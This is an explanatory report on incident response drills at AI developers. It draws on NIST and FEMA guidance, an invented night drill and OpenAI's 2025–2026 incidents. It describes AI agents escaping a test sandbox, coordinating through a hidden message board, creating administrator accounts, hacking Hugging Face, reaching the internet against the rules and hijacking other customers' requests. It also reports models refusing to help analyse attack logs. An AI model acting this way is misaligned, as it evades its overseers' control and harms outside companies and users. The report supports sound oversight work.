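# Training and drills for incident response teams at AI developers

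## What AI incident responders do and what a drill tests

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, keep running their models after release. Customers use a model through an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The model usually stays on computers the developer controls, so when something goes wrong, the developer can block a user, restore an older version or switch the model off.

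The incident response team detects, contains, investigates and reports safety and security incidents. Incidents can start at any hour, so team members share an on-call rotation, a schedule that requires whoever is on duty to be reachable and to respond. A written plan sets out what they should do, and drills test how much of it they can carry out in the middle of the night.

### The incidents

An AI developer has to be ready for at least four kinds of incident: a harmful model update, large-scale misuse, theft of model weights, and an agent acting outside its permitted environment.

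On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT product, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) linked this behaviour to concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. Three days later, on Monday the 28th, the company began a rollback, which replaces a deployed model with an earlier version. Free users had the older version back overnight and paying users were due to get it later on the 29th, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

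The other three are invented cases from *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), the first detailed public proposal for incident response at AI developers. In its misuse case, a company raises the number of requests that customers may send per hour, which lets them run agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, without interruption. Journalists then discover that a political group is using such agents to destabilise a small country's government, and the company's staff learn of it from the press.

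Model weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. In the leaked-weights case, people use the leaked model to devise prompt injection attacks on a second company's model. These attacks are inputs written to get a model past its safeguards. The second company cannot fix the vulnerabilities fast enough and withdraws its model from all users. The company that lost the weights has even fewer options, because it cannot switch off a copy on somebody else's computers. O'Brien and colleagues therefore limit their framework to models whose developers still control access.

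In the last case, which runs overnight, a user asks an agent to develop a universal antiviral drug, and the agent decides it needs more computing power. It starts to hijack requests that customers have sent to other copies of the same model and replaces them with its own. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15 per cent of answers have nothing to do with what the customer asked. An hour later, the share is about 30 per cent.

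### From alert to recovery

O'Brien and colleagues divide AI incident response into preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. They adapted these stages from computer security guidance by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition of that guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), divides the response itself into detect, respond and recover.

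Incident response starts with detection. Automated monitors may flag dangerous outputs or odd patterns of use, but the first sign may also be a customer's complaint, a security researcher's report or a newspaper article. Someone on duty then has to triage the alert, deciding whether it is real and how urgent it is. It may be a false alarm, or a correct detection of something harmless, such as a security test that the company approved.

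If the alert is real and serious, somebody declares an incident. The declaration matters because people stop investigating separately and one person, the incident commander, starts directing the response and assigning the other roles.

Containment is the effort to stop the harm from spreading. O'Brien and colleagues call the measures for doing this deployment corrections. Staff can block particular users or allow only approved ones, cap the number of requests, filter outputs, cut off a model's access to outside tools, or forbid high-stakes uses. More drastically, they can take the model off the market, cut the power to the machines that run it, or destroy it. A developer can combine these measures and set some to trigger automatically where a human would be too slow.

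Nelson and colleagues note that an organisation's leaders may hold the authority to shut down critical services, and they recommend that written policy specify which roles have it. In the invented night case, the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. An automatic limit has already cut off most customers because more than 3 per cent of answers were unsatisfactory, but a small group of essential customers still has access. By 5 a.m. the duty team has worked out that the strange requests all concern biology and that customers never sent them. The team leader consults the plan and shuts the model down without asking anyone, which is possible only because somebody gave the duty team this power in advance. The framework offers Toyota's production lines, where any worker could pull a cord to stop production, as one model for sharing such authority.

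Incident handlers investigate throughout the response, collecting evidence and looking for the root cause with help from the engineers who run the affected systems. They sometimes hold off on an obvious containment step so that an attacker does not notice them watching.

Reporting an incident involves people who don't work on the systems. Lawyers determine which laws and contracts apply. Some of those laws set deadlines; California, for example, requires developers to report what it calls a critical safety incident. Communications staff deal with the press and the public. Others warn government agencies, rival developers whose models may have the same flaw, and customers, starting with those whose services could endanger someone if the model suddenly became unavailable.

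Recovery means restoring service safely. O'Brien and colleagues want extensive testing first, ideally with outside auditors, and then a review of why the company's earlier checks missed the problem.

Their framework also calls for training in which operators practise the plan on events that are likely or would be very damaging, and learn what to do about behaviour that nobody has foreseen. More than a year later, *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) found no clear and detailed plan for incidents after release in the published safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Anthropic had committed to developing internal procedures for such incidents but gave no further detail. The companies may have had fuller plans that they had not published.

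### How a model fault differs from an outage

Software companies have long experience handling outages, and much of it applies to AI incidents. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account of the April update to a good outage postmortem, except that the fault was in the model's personality. That difference makes the responders' work harder in several ways.

Everyone can see when an outage stops a service. The flattering version of GPT-4o still answered every question. A fault like that appears in the content of the answers, and perhaps only in some of them. Language models can also give different answers to the same request, so a responder who repeats a customer's request may get a good reply and learn nothing about the fault.

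Diagnosis may then require someone who knows how the company trained the model. An infrastructure engineer can see that requests are failing, but a researcher is better placed to tell whether a strange behaviour comes from the latest training run, a customer's instructions or an attacker. That researcher may not be on the on-call rotation. O'Brien and colleagues put AI development staff on the response team, along with security, legal and communications staff, business units and outside experts, but being on the team does not guarantee that the development staff can be reached on a weekend.

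Rollback, the standard fix for a bad software release, is also less certain to work, because an earlier version of a model may share the flaw. In the invented night case, the company refuses to restore any older model until it knows whether those models would behave the same way. A proper fix may require more training, followed by tests to check that the fix has not caused new problems.

Finally, shutting a model down can harm people who rely on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on them. Withdrawing a model that hundreds of companies use in their software would be more disruptive, and O'Brien and colleagues think a sudden loss of service could kill people in some industries. They suggest that safety-critical customers arrange a fallback beforehand, such as an older model, ordinary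 software or human staff. The duty team has to weigh the harm of acting against the harm of waiting, usually with incomplete evidence, and they can practise this judgement in drills.

### Kinds of practice

Most of the vocabulary for drills comes from two American guides. The first is NIST's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), which is voluntary for private companies. Nelson and colleagues still refer readers to it. The second is the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), which the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wrote for disaster services and others.

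A tabletop exercise is an in-person discussion in which a facilitator presents a scenario and asks each participant what they would do, while a data collector takes notes. Grance and colleagues say it lasts two to eight hours and recommend that senior managers and operational staff hold separate sessions before a joint one. A tabletop is inexpensive and good at exposing gaps in a plan, such as two people who both believe they are in charge or a decision that nobody has been assigned to make. It doesn't test how quickly people can respond. A participant who says "I would cut off the agent's access" also hasn't shown that the control works or that they have permission to use it.

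In a functional exercise, people perform their duties in a simulated environment, in real time or close to it. The exercise often opens with a phone call. Controllers then send messages from a prepared list, while people called simulators play outsiders such as the police or a government agency. The exercise may last several hours to several days. It tests coordination under pressure, including whether the right information reaches the right people. It does not test the real tools, because the environment is simulated, and FEMA notes that the movement of people and equipment is usually simulated as well.

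FEMA uses "drill" more narrowly, for practising one function against a set standard. NIST's guide reserves "test" for systems, as when an organisation cuts the power to a machine or checks whether a chain of phone calls reaches everybody within a time limit. A live drill combines the two ideas by timing responders as they carry out the real steps on real or duplicate systems. It can expose a missing permission, a dead phone number or a shutdown command that takes forty minutes. It tests diagnosis poorly, because whoever planted the fault already knows the cause and probably chose a fault that can be diagnosed. A duplicate system may also differ from the real one, while a drill on the real one can disrupt customers.

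In an unannounced drill, the responders do not know the date and time beforehand. An off-hours drill takes place at night, at a weekend or on a holiday. Both differ greatly from ordinary practice. Grance and colleagues advise planners to send participants a written invitation as early as possible, and they suggest briefings a week or more before a functional exercise. Such notice is sensible for people who are learning a plan, but invited people turn up awake, with charged laptops. The exercise therefore does not test the on-shift crew (the staff present or on duty when an incident starts) or augmentation (calling in more staff within a time limit).

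What a drill tests also depends on whether it is announced and when it is held. An unannounced drill on a Tuesday afternoon catches people unprepared, but the whole company is around to help. An announced drill at night involves a realistically small crew, but they know to have their phones ready. Only an unannounced off-hours drill comes close to the conditions of a real Sunday-morning incident. Such drills disrupt sleep and strain goodwill, so a company can hold only a limited number, and each provides a single sample. More frequent and gentler practice still helps limit skill decay, the loss of a trained skill over time.

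### An invented drill: 02:40 on a Sunday

The company, people, times and targets in this example are all invented.

At 02:40 on Sunday 8 November, an evaluator sets off an alert on a copy of the company's systems. An AI agent working on a customer's code has found a password in a log file and used it to enter a server outside its sandbox, the closed environment it is allowed to work in. The on-call engineer, security analyst and incident commander are asleep at home and did not know that a drill was coming.

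The first page goes to the engineer, whose phone is on silent. After five minutes the system pages the analyst, who acknowledges at 02:47. The analyst checks that the login is not part of an approved security test and wakes the commander, who declares an incident at 03:06. The commander decides to cut off the agent's access to tools and leave the ordinary chat service running. The analyst tries to do this, but the analyst's account lacks the permission.

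The commander phones the head of infrastructure, who does not answer. While waiting, the commander reaches the on-call lawyer and communications officer, and both are on the line by 03:36. At 03:41 a deputy in infrastructure picks up and grants permission, and by 03:52 the analyst has contained the agent. The commander also wants to ask the researcher who trained the agent whether other copies might do the same. The researcher is not on the rotation and still has not answered when the evaluator ends the drill at 05:00.

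| Step | Target | Achieved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | 02:45 | 02:47 | 2 minutes late |
| Declaration | 03:00 | 03:06 | 6 minutes late |
| Containment | 03:25 | 03:52 | 27 minutes late |
| Notification of legal and communications staff | 03:40 | 03:36 | Met |
| Researcher joins the response | 04:10 | Not by 05:00 | Failed |

Targets of this kind need to be worded so that an evaluator can tell whether the crew met them. FEMA builds each one from a task, a size and a time limit. For an AI developer, a target might be "Within 45 minutes of the alert, cut off tool access for every running copy of the agent." "Contain the agent quickly" is useless to an evaluator because it gives no size or time limit.

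The after-action report records what the drill showed and what the company must correct. Grance and colleagues include the scope, objectives, scenario, list of participants, observations and recommendations. Their exercise staff also keep a form with the planned and actual time of every message they send to participants. For this drill, the report would name the three people on shift, the three who joined them (the lawyer, the communications officer and the infrastructure deputy) and the two who did not answer (the head of infrastructure and the researcher). It would also give the start time and state that nobody had been warned, because the same results would mean something different if the drill had been announced or held on a Tuesday afternoon.

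Timing each step separately also shows where the delay arose. Containment came 27 minutes late. The crew was 6 minutes behind by the time of the declaration and lost the other 21 mainly looking for someone who could grant a permission. FEMA recommends that evaluators keep asking for the cause behind each cause, then give every correction an owner and a deadline.

| Failure | Cause | Correction | Owner | Deadline |
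|---|---|---|---|---|
| First page unanswered | Phone on silent | Let pages override silent mode; test each phone at the start of a duty week | On-call manager | 15 November |
| Late containment | Only daytime staff could cut off an agent's tools | Give the on-call analyst and commander that permission | Head of infrastructure | 22 November |
| No researcher | Rotation covers engineers and security staff only | Put a researcher on call for each deployed agent | Head of research | 8 December |

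Someone then has to track each line of the table until the work is finished and check that it solved the problem. To check the permission, another crew has to cut off an agent at night without calling anyone first.

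## OpenAI: the yearly drills proposed in 2023 and the incidents of 2026

OpenAI planned yearly safety drills in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tests its models for dangerous abilities and decides whether they are safe to release. OpenAI (2023) published that version, marked "Beta", on 18 December 2023, and removed the drills from the framework sixteen months later. In 2026, two serious incidents gave outsiders some evidence of how its staff respond to a real alert.

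### The drill clause

The beta framework listed safety drills among its accountability measures, along with outside audits. OpenAI reasoned that some emergencies would develop quickly, so staff should work out a default response to foreseeable scenarios and practise it until the organisation had "muscle memory". They should also consider how to test that response against "the pressures of our business or our culture". Drills usually look for gaps in a plan, but they can also show whether staff delay stopping a model because the company would lose money or research time.

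The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from several departments, was to call the drills "at a recommended minimum yearly basis". The Preparedness team, which tested models for dangerous abilities, would manage them. The yearly minimum was only a recommendation, and decisions about drills followed the framework's usual process, in which the panel's chair made a recommendation, the company's leadership decided, and the board could overrule the leadership. Read literally, the framework gave the panel no power to hold a drill that the chief executive did not want.

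The clause left most practical questions open, including whether the drills would be tabletop exercises or live, whether participants would be warned, what time of day they would take place, and what would count as passing. OpenAI promised to document reports and decisions under the framework, along with any audit trails from the accountability measures, and to make them visible to its board and staff, but it did not promise to publish them.

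OpenAI dropped the drill clause from the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, which mentions drills only in its list of changes. OpenAI wrote there that it would "deprioritize safety drills" in favour of continuously red-teaming its safeguards (attacking them to find weaknesses) and assessing how well they work.

There is a fair case for the change. OpenAI releases models far more often than once a year, and a red team can attack each new model's safeguards. But red-teaming mostly leaves out the people behind those safeguards, whom a drill tests. A red team might show that a monitor catches nearly every attack without showing whether the engineer who receives the alert on a Saturday evening knows how to stop the model or feels authorized to do so.

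The second version mentions human response in a few places. For models with high-risk abilities, OpenAI requires on-call staff to watch security logs around the clock. It also gives examples of evidence that could show its oversight of a misbehaving model works, including a study in which people with the right expertise "reliably understand and act on monitor flags" before serious harm occurs. Such a study would amount to a drill, but OpenAI did not commit to running one.

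The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework was still in use in the second half of 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks when it announced a separate governance document. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) included a promise to revise the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 update.

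It is less clear who would run a drill today. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists.

Neither version of the framework gives the date, scenario or result of any drill. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI held none, because the company had promised to show the records only to insiders. The word "deprioritize" is also inconclusive, since it could describe a programme that OpenAI ran and then let lapse, or one that never started.

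### The response plan in 2026

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It summarises an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The first report of an incident may come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then follow set procedures to decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams contain the problem and look for its root cause, and the company works out whether it must report the incident, for example under California's law. A second plan covers cybersecurity incidents.

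In the summary, OpenAI does not mention drills or any other practice of the plan. It refers to regular staff training only in a passage about insider threats. It claims "27/7/365" incident response, presumably meaning 24/7. After an incident, OpenAI "may also conduct a retrospective if needed". FEMA, by comparison, asks in its guide for an owner and a deadline for every correction. OpenAI promises to reassess the framework at least once every 12 months, but that review covers the adequacy of the document and would not show whether responders can carry out the plan.

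OpenAI also described response leads and on-call rotations in its answer to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety. In October 2026, when Axios was reporting on AI companies' scenario exercises, OpenAI referred to "preparedness exercises" in a statement.

The survey answer concerns staffing, and the people in an on-call rotation may or may not have practised responding to an incident. The statement to Axios is better evidence that OpenAI practises in some form, but "preparedness exercises" could mean a two-hour discussion among executives or an unannounced live drill at night. The phrase doesn't indicate how often the exercises take place, at what hours, or whether anyone writes an after-action report.

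### April 2025: a faulty update over a weekend

OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o on Friday 25 April, ten days after it published the change to its drill policy. No public evidence connects the two. A drill under the old clause would probably have rehearsed something else, because flattery fell far below the framework's threshold for severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

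The episode is still a useful example of a response that started on a weekend. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because other test results looked good. OpenAI later said that staff spent the two days after the release watching usage and user feedback, and by Sunday could see that the model was not behaving as intended.

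Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the flattery. The full rollback followed on Monday and took about a day because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. The problem was fully corrected about four days after the release. OpenAI promised afterwards to let problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, block a launch.

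### July 2026: three weekend alerts

The second case was much more serious. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that the company never meant to release. Agents running on these models got out of the test environment, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

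On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. The table below lists events from that report, with weekdays added from the calendar.

| Date in 2026 | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders of incident response do not learn of its significance |
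| Saturday 27 June | A monitoring tool flags an agent scanning the internal network | On-call staff trace the scan to the test and advise that it need not stop |
| Sunday 5 July | An internal software server has failed, and responders find an unauthorised user on it | Responders take the server offline and rebuild it; tests resume on Tuesday |
| Thursday 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | On Friday, OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
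| Sunday 19 July | A monitoring tool flags unusual account activity | Responders investigate and begin to stop the tests |
| Monday 20 July | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, and the two companies connect their investigations |
| Tuesday 21 July | | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

All three alerts on OpenAI's own systems came on weekends, the second on a US national holiday weekend. With only three alerts, this may be chance. But agents in a long test keep running through weekends, so a developer that runs tests around the clock should expect many of its alerts to come when few people are at work.

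On 27 June, the responders advised against stopping the test, even though the monitoring tool had worked and they had correctly identified the source of the activity. They had also worked out that agents were using the software server as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network.

The alert was dangerous because the agents had moved on to systems that were not part of the test. By then they had held administrator access to the server since the previous day. But the alert came from an approved security test of whether a model could attack computers, so scanning a network may have looked like part of the agents' job. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff gave the advice they did, so it is impossible to tell whether they feared the effects of an interruption, lacked the authority to stop the test or misjudged the danger.

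OpenAI's response on 5 July was fast by the standards of an ordinary outage. According to its log, the security incident opened at 19:50 UTC, which was 12:50 on Sunday afternoon in San Francisco, where the company is based. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than five and a half hours later. Responders removed shared credentials and blocked the flaw that the agents had used. Tests resumed on 7 July, and at 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents reached the internet again by another route.

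One team had seen the message board in late May, and the on-call staff had seen it on 27 June, but OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July response did not know the board existed or realise that the agents' communication was important. The responders repaired a compromised server without recognising that agents were working together to get out. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published with the technical report, OpenAI acknowledged weaknesses in how it had escalated early warnings and said that some of them should have led to an earlier response.

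Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to its own timeline as summarised in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, and announced the intrusion three days later. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised its mistake when it asked for help revoking the credentials it had found and Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them.

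OpenAI's discovery was also partly luck. The alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own research systems, which played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face had meanwhile found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation, so the connection would probably have come out anyway, but perhaps later.

Responders moved quickly once they understood the incident. In the first hours of 20 July they shut down six groups of programs that the agents had started, disabled 311 message-board repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. They did this work outside office hours in San Francisco, on Sunday evening if the recorded times are in UTC or early on Monday morning if they are local.

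Full containment took ten days from the alert. By 23 July, staff had locked away the weights and reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down. On 29 July, they found one more saved version of the model still in use and shut it down. Responders can stop every copy of a model only if they have a complete list of where it is running, and a live drill is a good way to check whether they have one.

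By the dates in OpenAI's report, the company took nine days to tell Hugging Face, from 11 to 20 July, though Tom's Hardware put the delay at ten. OpenAI made its part public a day later. In that first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, but did not mention the alert of 27 June or the server compromise of 5 July. It disclosed both five weeks later in the technical report. People who judge a response from a company's first statement are therefore likely to miss important parts of the timeline.

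Hugging Face's responders wanted an AI model to help them analyse the attack logs, but Tom's Hardware reports that two of Anthropic's models refused because the logs contained real attack commands. The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A drill with realistic logs would have revealed the problem before the attack, when it would have been less disruptive.

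### What OpenAI changed after July

According to its August statement on pacing, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.

OpenAI also rewrote its rules for alerts. The monitoring system should now raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing is now the default for these alerts, whereas on 27 June responders apparently needed a reason to stop the test. The change should make the decision easier for a tired person working alone.

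The rule also brings researchers into the response from the start. This matters because a security analyst may recognise a network scan but not know whether the model has behaved this way before.

In the technical report, OpenAI promised further additions to its incident response plan that would define which behaviour requires escalation, how staff should escalate it, which teams must join the response, and who may pause a run or approve its restart. In its May summary of the plan, the company had already promised procedures for judging severity and notifying teams, but the late-May warnings did not reach the people who needed them.

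None of these additions commits OpenAI to practising incident response. The company did promise regular automated tests of its security controls, along with tools for halting tests across the whole company. Like the red-teaming that replaced drills in 2025, such automated tests check the systems but not the responders' judgement.

### September 2026: a fast alert and a slow stop

The first publicly known test of the new arrangements came on Sunday 20 September. During a training run, an agent that was supposed to have no access to the live internet found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. The harm appears to have been small, but the event showed that an assumption behind OpenAI's safety case for the run was false.

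Detection worked well. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That was very fast for a Sunday, given that the crew in the invented 02:40 drill took seven minutes to acknowledge the alert.

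The automatic shutdown of the run failed, as Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) also reported. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), drawing on OpenAI's own report, adds that the failure led to confusion about whether the run should have stopped. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a person had acknowledged the alert.

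OpenAI had announced its 30-minute rule only a month earlier. If unauthorised internet access counted as one of the most serious alerts, the stop came about two hours late. Although the rule had removed one source of doubt, the automatic shutdown created a new one, because a responder who expects a run to stop automatically and sees it still going may reasonably wonder whether the system has classified the alert as harmless.

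A live drill can find this sort of fault. If evaluators had triggered a real top-priority alert on an unimportant training run, they would have learned whether the automatic shutdown worked and, if it didn't, what the on-call responder did. OpenAI may have held such a drill and missed the fault, or held one on a different system.

After stopping the run, OpenAI halted all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and attacked the system again to look for further gaps. It decided never to resume training the model involved. The news was public by 26 September, at most five business days after the incident. This was within the limit of six business days that OpenAI had set itself on 16 September for straightforward cases, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*.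 The limit is 12 business days for cases that need a minor investigation, and complicated ones can take longer.

The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published on 18 November. The summary also describes a new system called Control Room, which can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of receiving an order to stop. It operates from the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team has not built its own shutdown.

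Control Room's 35-second switch addresses the mechanical half of September's delay, but it doesn't shorten the other half, which was the time people took to decide. OpenAI's longer-term answer is to automate the decision in the worst cases. In guidelines published on 29 September, it recommended that a high-priority alert should notify an on-call person and pause the run automatically, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Automation of this kind had just failed in September, so somebody still has to know what to do when the run does not pause.

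### What real incidents can prove about training

A real incident is a better test than a drill in some ways, because responders get no warning, the hour may be inconvenient, and the crew is whoever is on duty. The alerts of June, July and September were in effect unannounced off-hours tests. They show that OpenAI can get a person to look at an alert within minutes on a Sunday, since it did so at least once. They also show that responders hesitated over the same decision in June and September, despite a new rule and new monitoring software introduced in between, so the hesitation is unlikely to be explained by one person having a bad day.

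The incidents prove much less about training. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the people on call during them had ever practised stopping a run. Even well-trained staff can misjudge something new, and in June nobody at the company had dealt with agents collaborating through a software server to escape a test. An easy case can also go well by luck when staff are untrained. Judging the effect of training would require comparing responders who had practised with similar responders who had not, and the incidents do not allow that comparison.

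Comparing July with September also cannot show whether practice improved OpenAI's response. The September response was far quicker, but OpenAI had installed better monitors by then, its staff were on edge after the summer, and the September incident was simpler. Any of these could explain the difference, even if staff had not practiced at all.

The sample is also skewed, because outsiders hear about the incidents that a company notices and then chooses, or is obliged, to disclose. An alert that an on-call engineer handled quickly and well may never become public, so OpenAI's responders could be better than these cases suggest. They could also be worse, if other alerts were handled like the one in June but no break-in exposed them.

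Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself. The security company CrowdStrike helped to validate OpenAI's main findings about the events of July. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, independently reviewed how the models had behaved, but OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing its own response process.

OpenAI has already done part of what a better test would require. Business Today reports that the company replayed the recorded activity from July through its new monitoring system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay tested only the software, and an alert may not be enough, since the monitoring tool in June had also raised one two weeks before the break-in and the test carried on. To test the staff's response, OpenAI could run the same recording, with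 the details disguised, for whoever is on call one Sunday and time how long they take to stop the agents.

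## What other AI developers disclose about their drills

Outsiders could examine how OpenAI responded to real incidents, but for the other developers, most of the public evidence about preparation is what the companies write about themselves. The best comparison comes from the Future of Life Institute, which asked companies in a survey for its *AI Safety Index* (2026) whether they had held an emergency drill in the past year. Only the Chinese developer Z.ai said it had.

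### The survey question

The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven outside experts assign the grades, mostly from public documents, and the institute sends each company a questionnaire to fill the gaps. One question concerns emergency response. The company can tick any of five items:

- the ability to roll back a deployed model worldwide within 12 hours, with a successful test in the past 12 months
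- the ability to tighten a model's safeguards or restrict particular functions worldwide, such as web browsing, also with a successful test in the past 12 months
- "at least one full live emergency response drill/simulation in the past 12 months"
- a written plan for AI safety incidents, with a threshold for starting the emergency response, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster
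- a 24-hour procedure for contacting the relevant government agencies about a particular kind of risk, such as a biological or cyber threat

It can also tick "None of the above" or write its own answer.

The plan and the drill are separate items, so a company can't count a written plan as a drill. But the drill item is loosely worded. The form doesn't define "full", and the slash before "simulation" might let a company count an exercise in which nobody touched a real control. Companies don't have to report whether the responders knew the date, what time the drill started, who took part or how long containment took, so the invented crew that contained its agent 27 minutes late and never reached the researcher would have met the requirement.

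The item about the plan has the opposite fault of bundling several things together. A company that has a good plan and a full roster but chooses a commander for each incident has no accurate box to tick. It would have to explain its arrangement in the free-text field or skip the question.

Five of the nine companies returned the survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) names Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral as the four that did not respond. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, more than a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the answers don't reflect any changes companies made afterwards.

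The Future of Life Institute had asked companies the same question for the previous edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December. Fortune (2025) reported that five of the eight companies in that edition replied.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Not disclosed in the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Ticked all five items | Ticked all five items | Date, hour, scenario, participants and result of any drill |
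| Anthropic | Referred to its published documents | Referred to its published documents | Whether it held a drill |
| OpenAI | Described its rollback ability and on-call rotations | Much the same text | Whether it held a drill |
| Google DeepMind | Blank | Blank | All five items |
| Meta | No survey returned | Blank | All five items |
| xAI | Blank | No survey returned | All five items |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | No survey returned | No survey returned | All five items |
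| Mistral | Not in the index | No survey returned | All five items |

The answers hardly changed in six months. Anthropic added one document to its list. OpenAI again cited its real rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 as evidence, although by June 2026 the rollback was more than 12 months old and fell outside the period the question covered.

### Z.ai's drill

Z.ai's answer is the only positive statement about a live drill in either edition, and there are several reasons to be careful with it.

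Nobody appears to have checked Z.ai's claim to have run drills. The institute publishes the answers companies select, and Z.ai gave no details that an outsider could follow up. A single drill in the autumn of 2025 would have justified its answers in both surveys, because each answer covers the preceding 12 months and the surveys were about half a year apart.

Z.ai also ticked the rollback item, but a rollback on its own servers doesn't change downloaded copies of the models whose weights it publishes, such as GLM 5.2.

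In the same survey, Z.ai put the technical staff of its Safety Center at "10+". Ten people are enough for an on-call rotation in which two are on duty at a time and each person serves every fifth week. But the load would be heavy if they also had to investigate incidents and do their ordinary work, and Z.ai doesn't say whether engineers from other teams share the work.

The rest of Z.ai's record is weak. It told the institute that it has no published safety framework, and the expert panel gave it a D− overall and an F for governance. The drill may still have happened. A company can operate its servers well even if it is bad at publishing policies, and a firm that runs a commercial service has practical reasons to rehearse a rollback.

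The Future of Life Institute has given Z.ai some credit for the items it ticked. The institute's background sheet on incident reporting, *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), splits the five items into seven numbered capabilities, which makes Z.ai's answer look fuller than it was. In another sheet for the 2025 edition, the institute cited the drill and the written plan as signs of "monitoring readiness", but noted that Z.ai had disclosed no formal or public plan. The 2026 edition lists "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure" among the company's strengths.

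A company that ticks every box on the institute's survey gets a favourable remark, while one that holds careful drills but prefers not to discuss them gets nothing. This gives companies an incentive to tick boxes, whatever the quality of their drills. The survey would be more informative if it asked for the date and starting hour of the latest drill and one correction that followed from it, which a company that had held a drill could give in two lines.

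### What a blank answer means

Google DeepMind and Meta returned the 2026 survey but left this question blank. A blank may not mean no, because both companies could have ticked "None of the above". No company ticked that option in either year.

Google DeepMind and Meta did answer other parts of the survey. Google DeepMind explained how it pays outside testers and what access it gives them, and Meta described its safety teams. So they seem to have chosen not to answer the question about drills. A company could have made that choice because it had no drills, because its lawyers objected, or because its practice didn't match the question's bundled wording.

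A blank cell could also be an editing error. The institute's published table has at least one misplaced answer, a comment about Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that appears under OpenAI as well as Google DeepMind. An editor who made that mistake could also have left an answer out. Such an error is unlikely to explain Google DeepMind's blanks in two successive editions, but the possibility is a good reason not to infer much from an empty cell.

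### Anthropic's documents

Anthropic answers by referring readers to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its transparency pages and, since 2026, its Frontier Compliance Framework. These give some information about incident response, mostly in the compliance framework.

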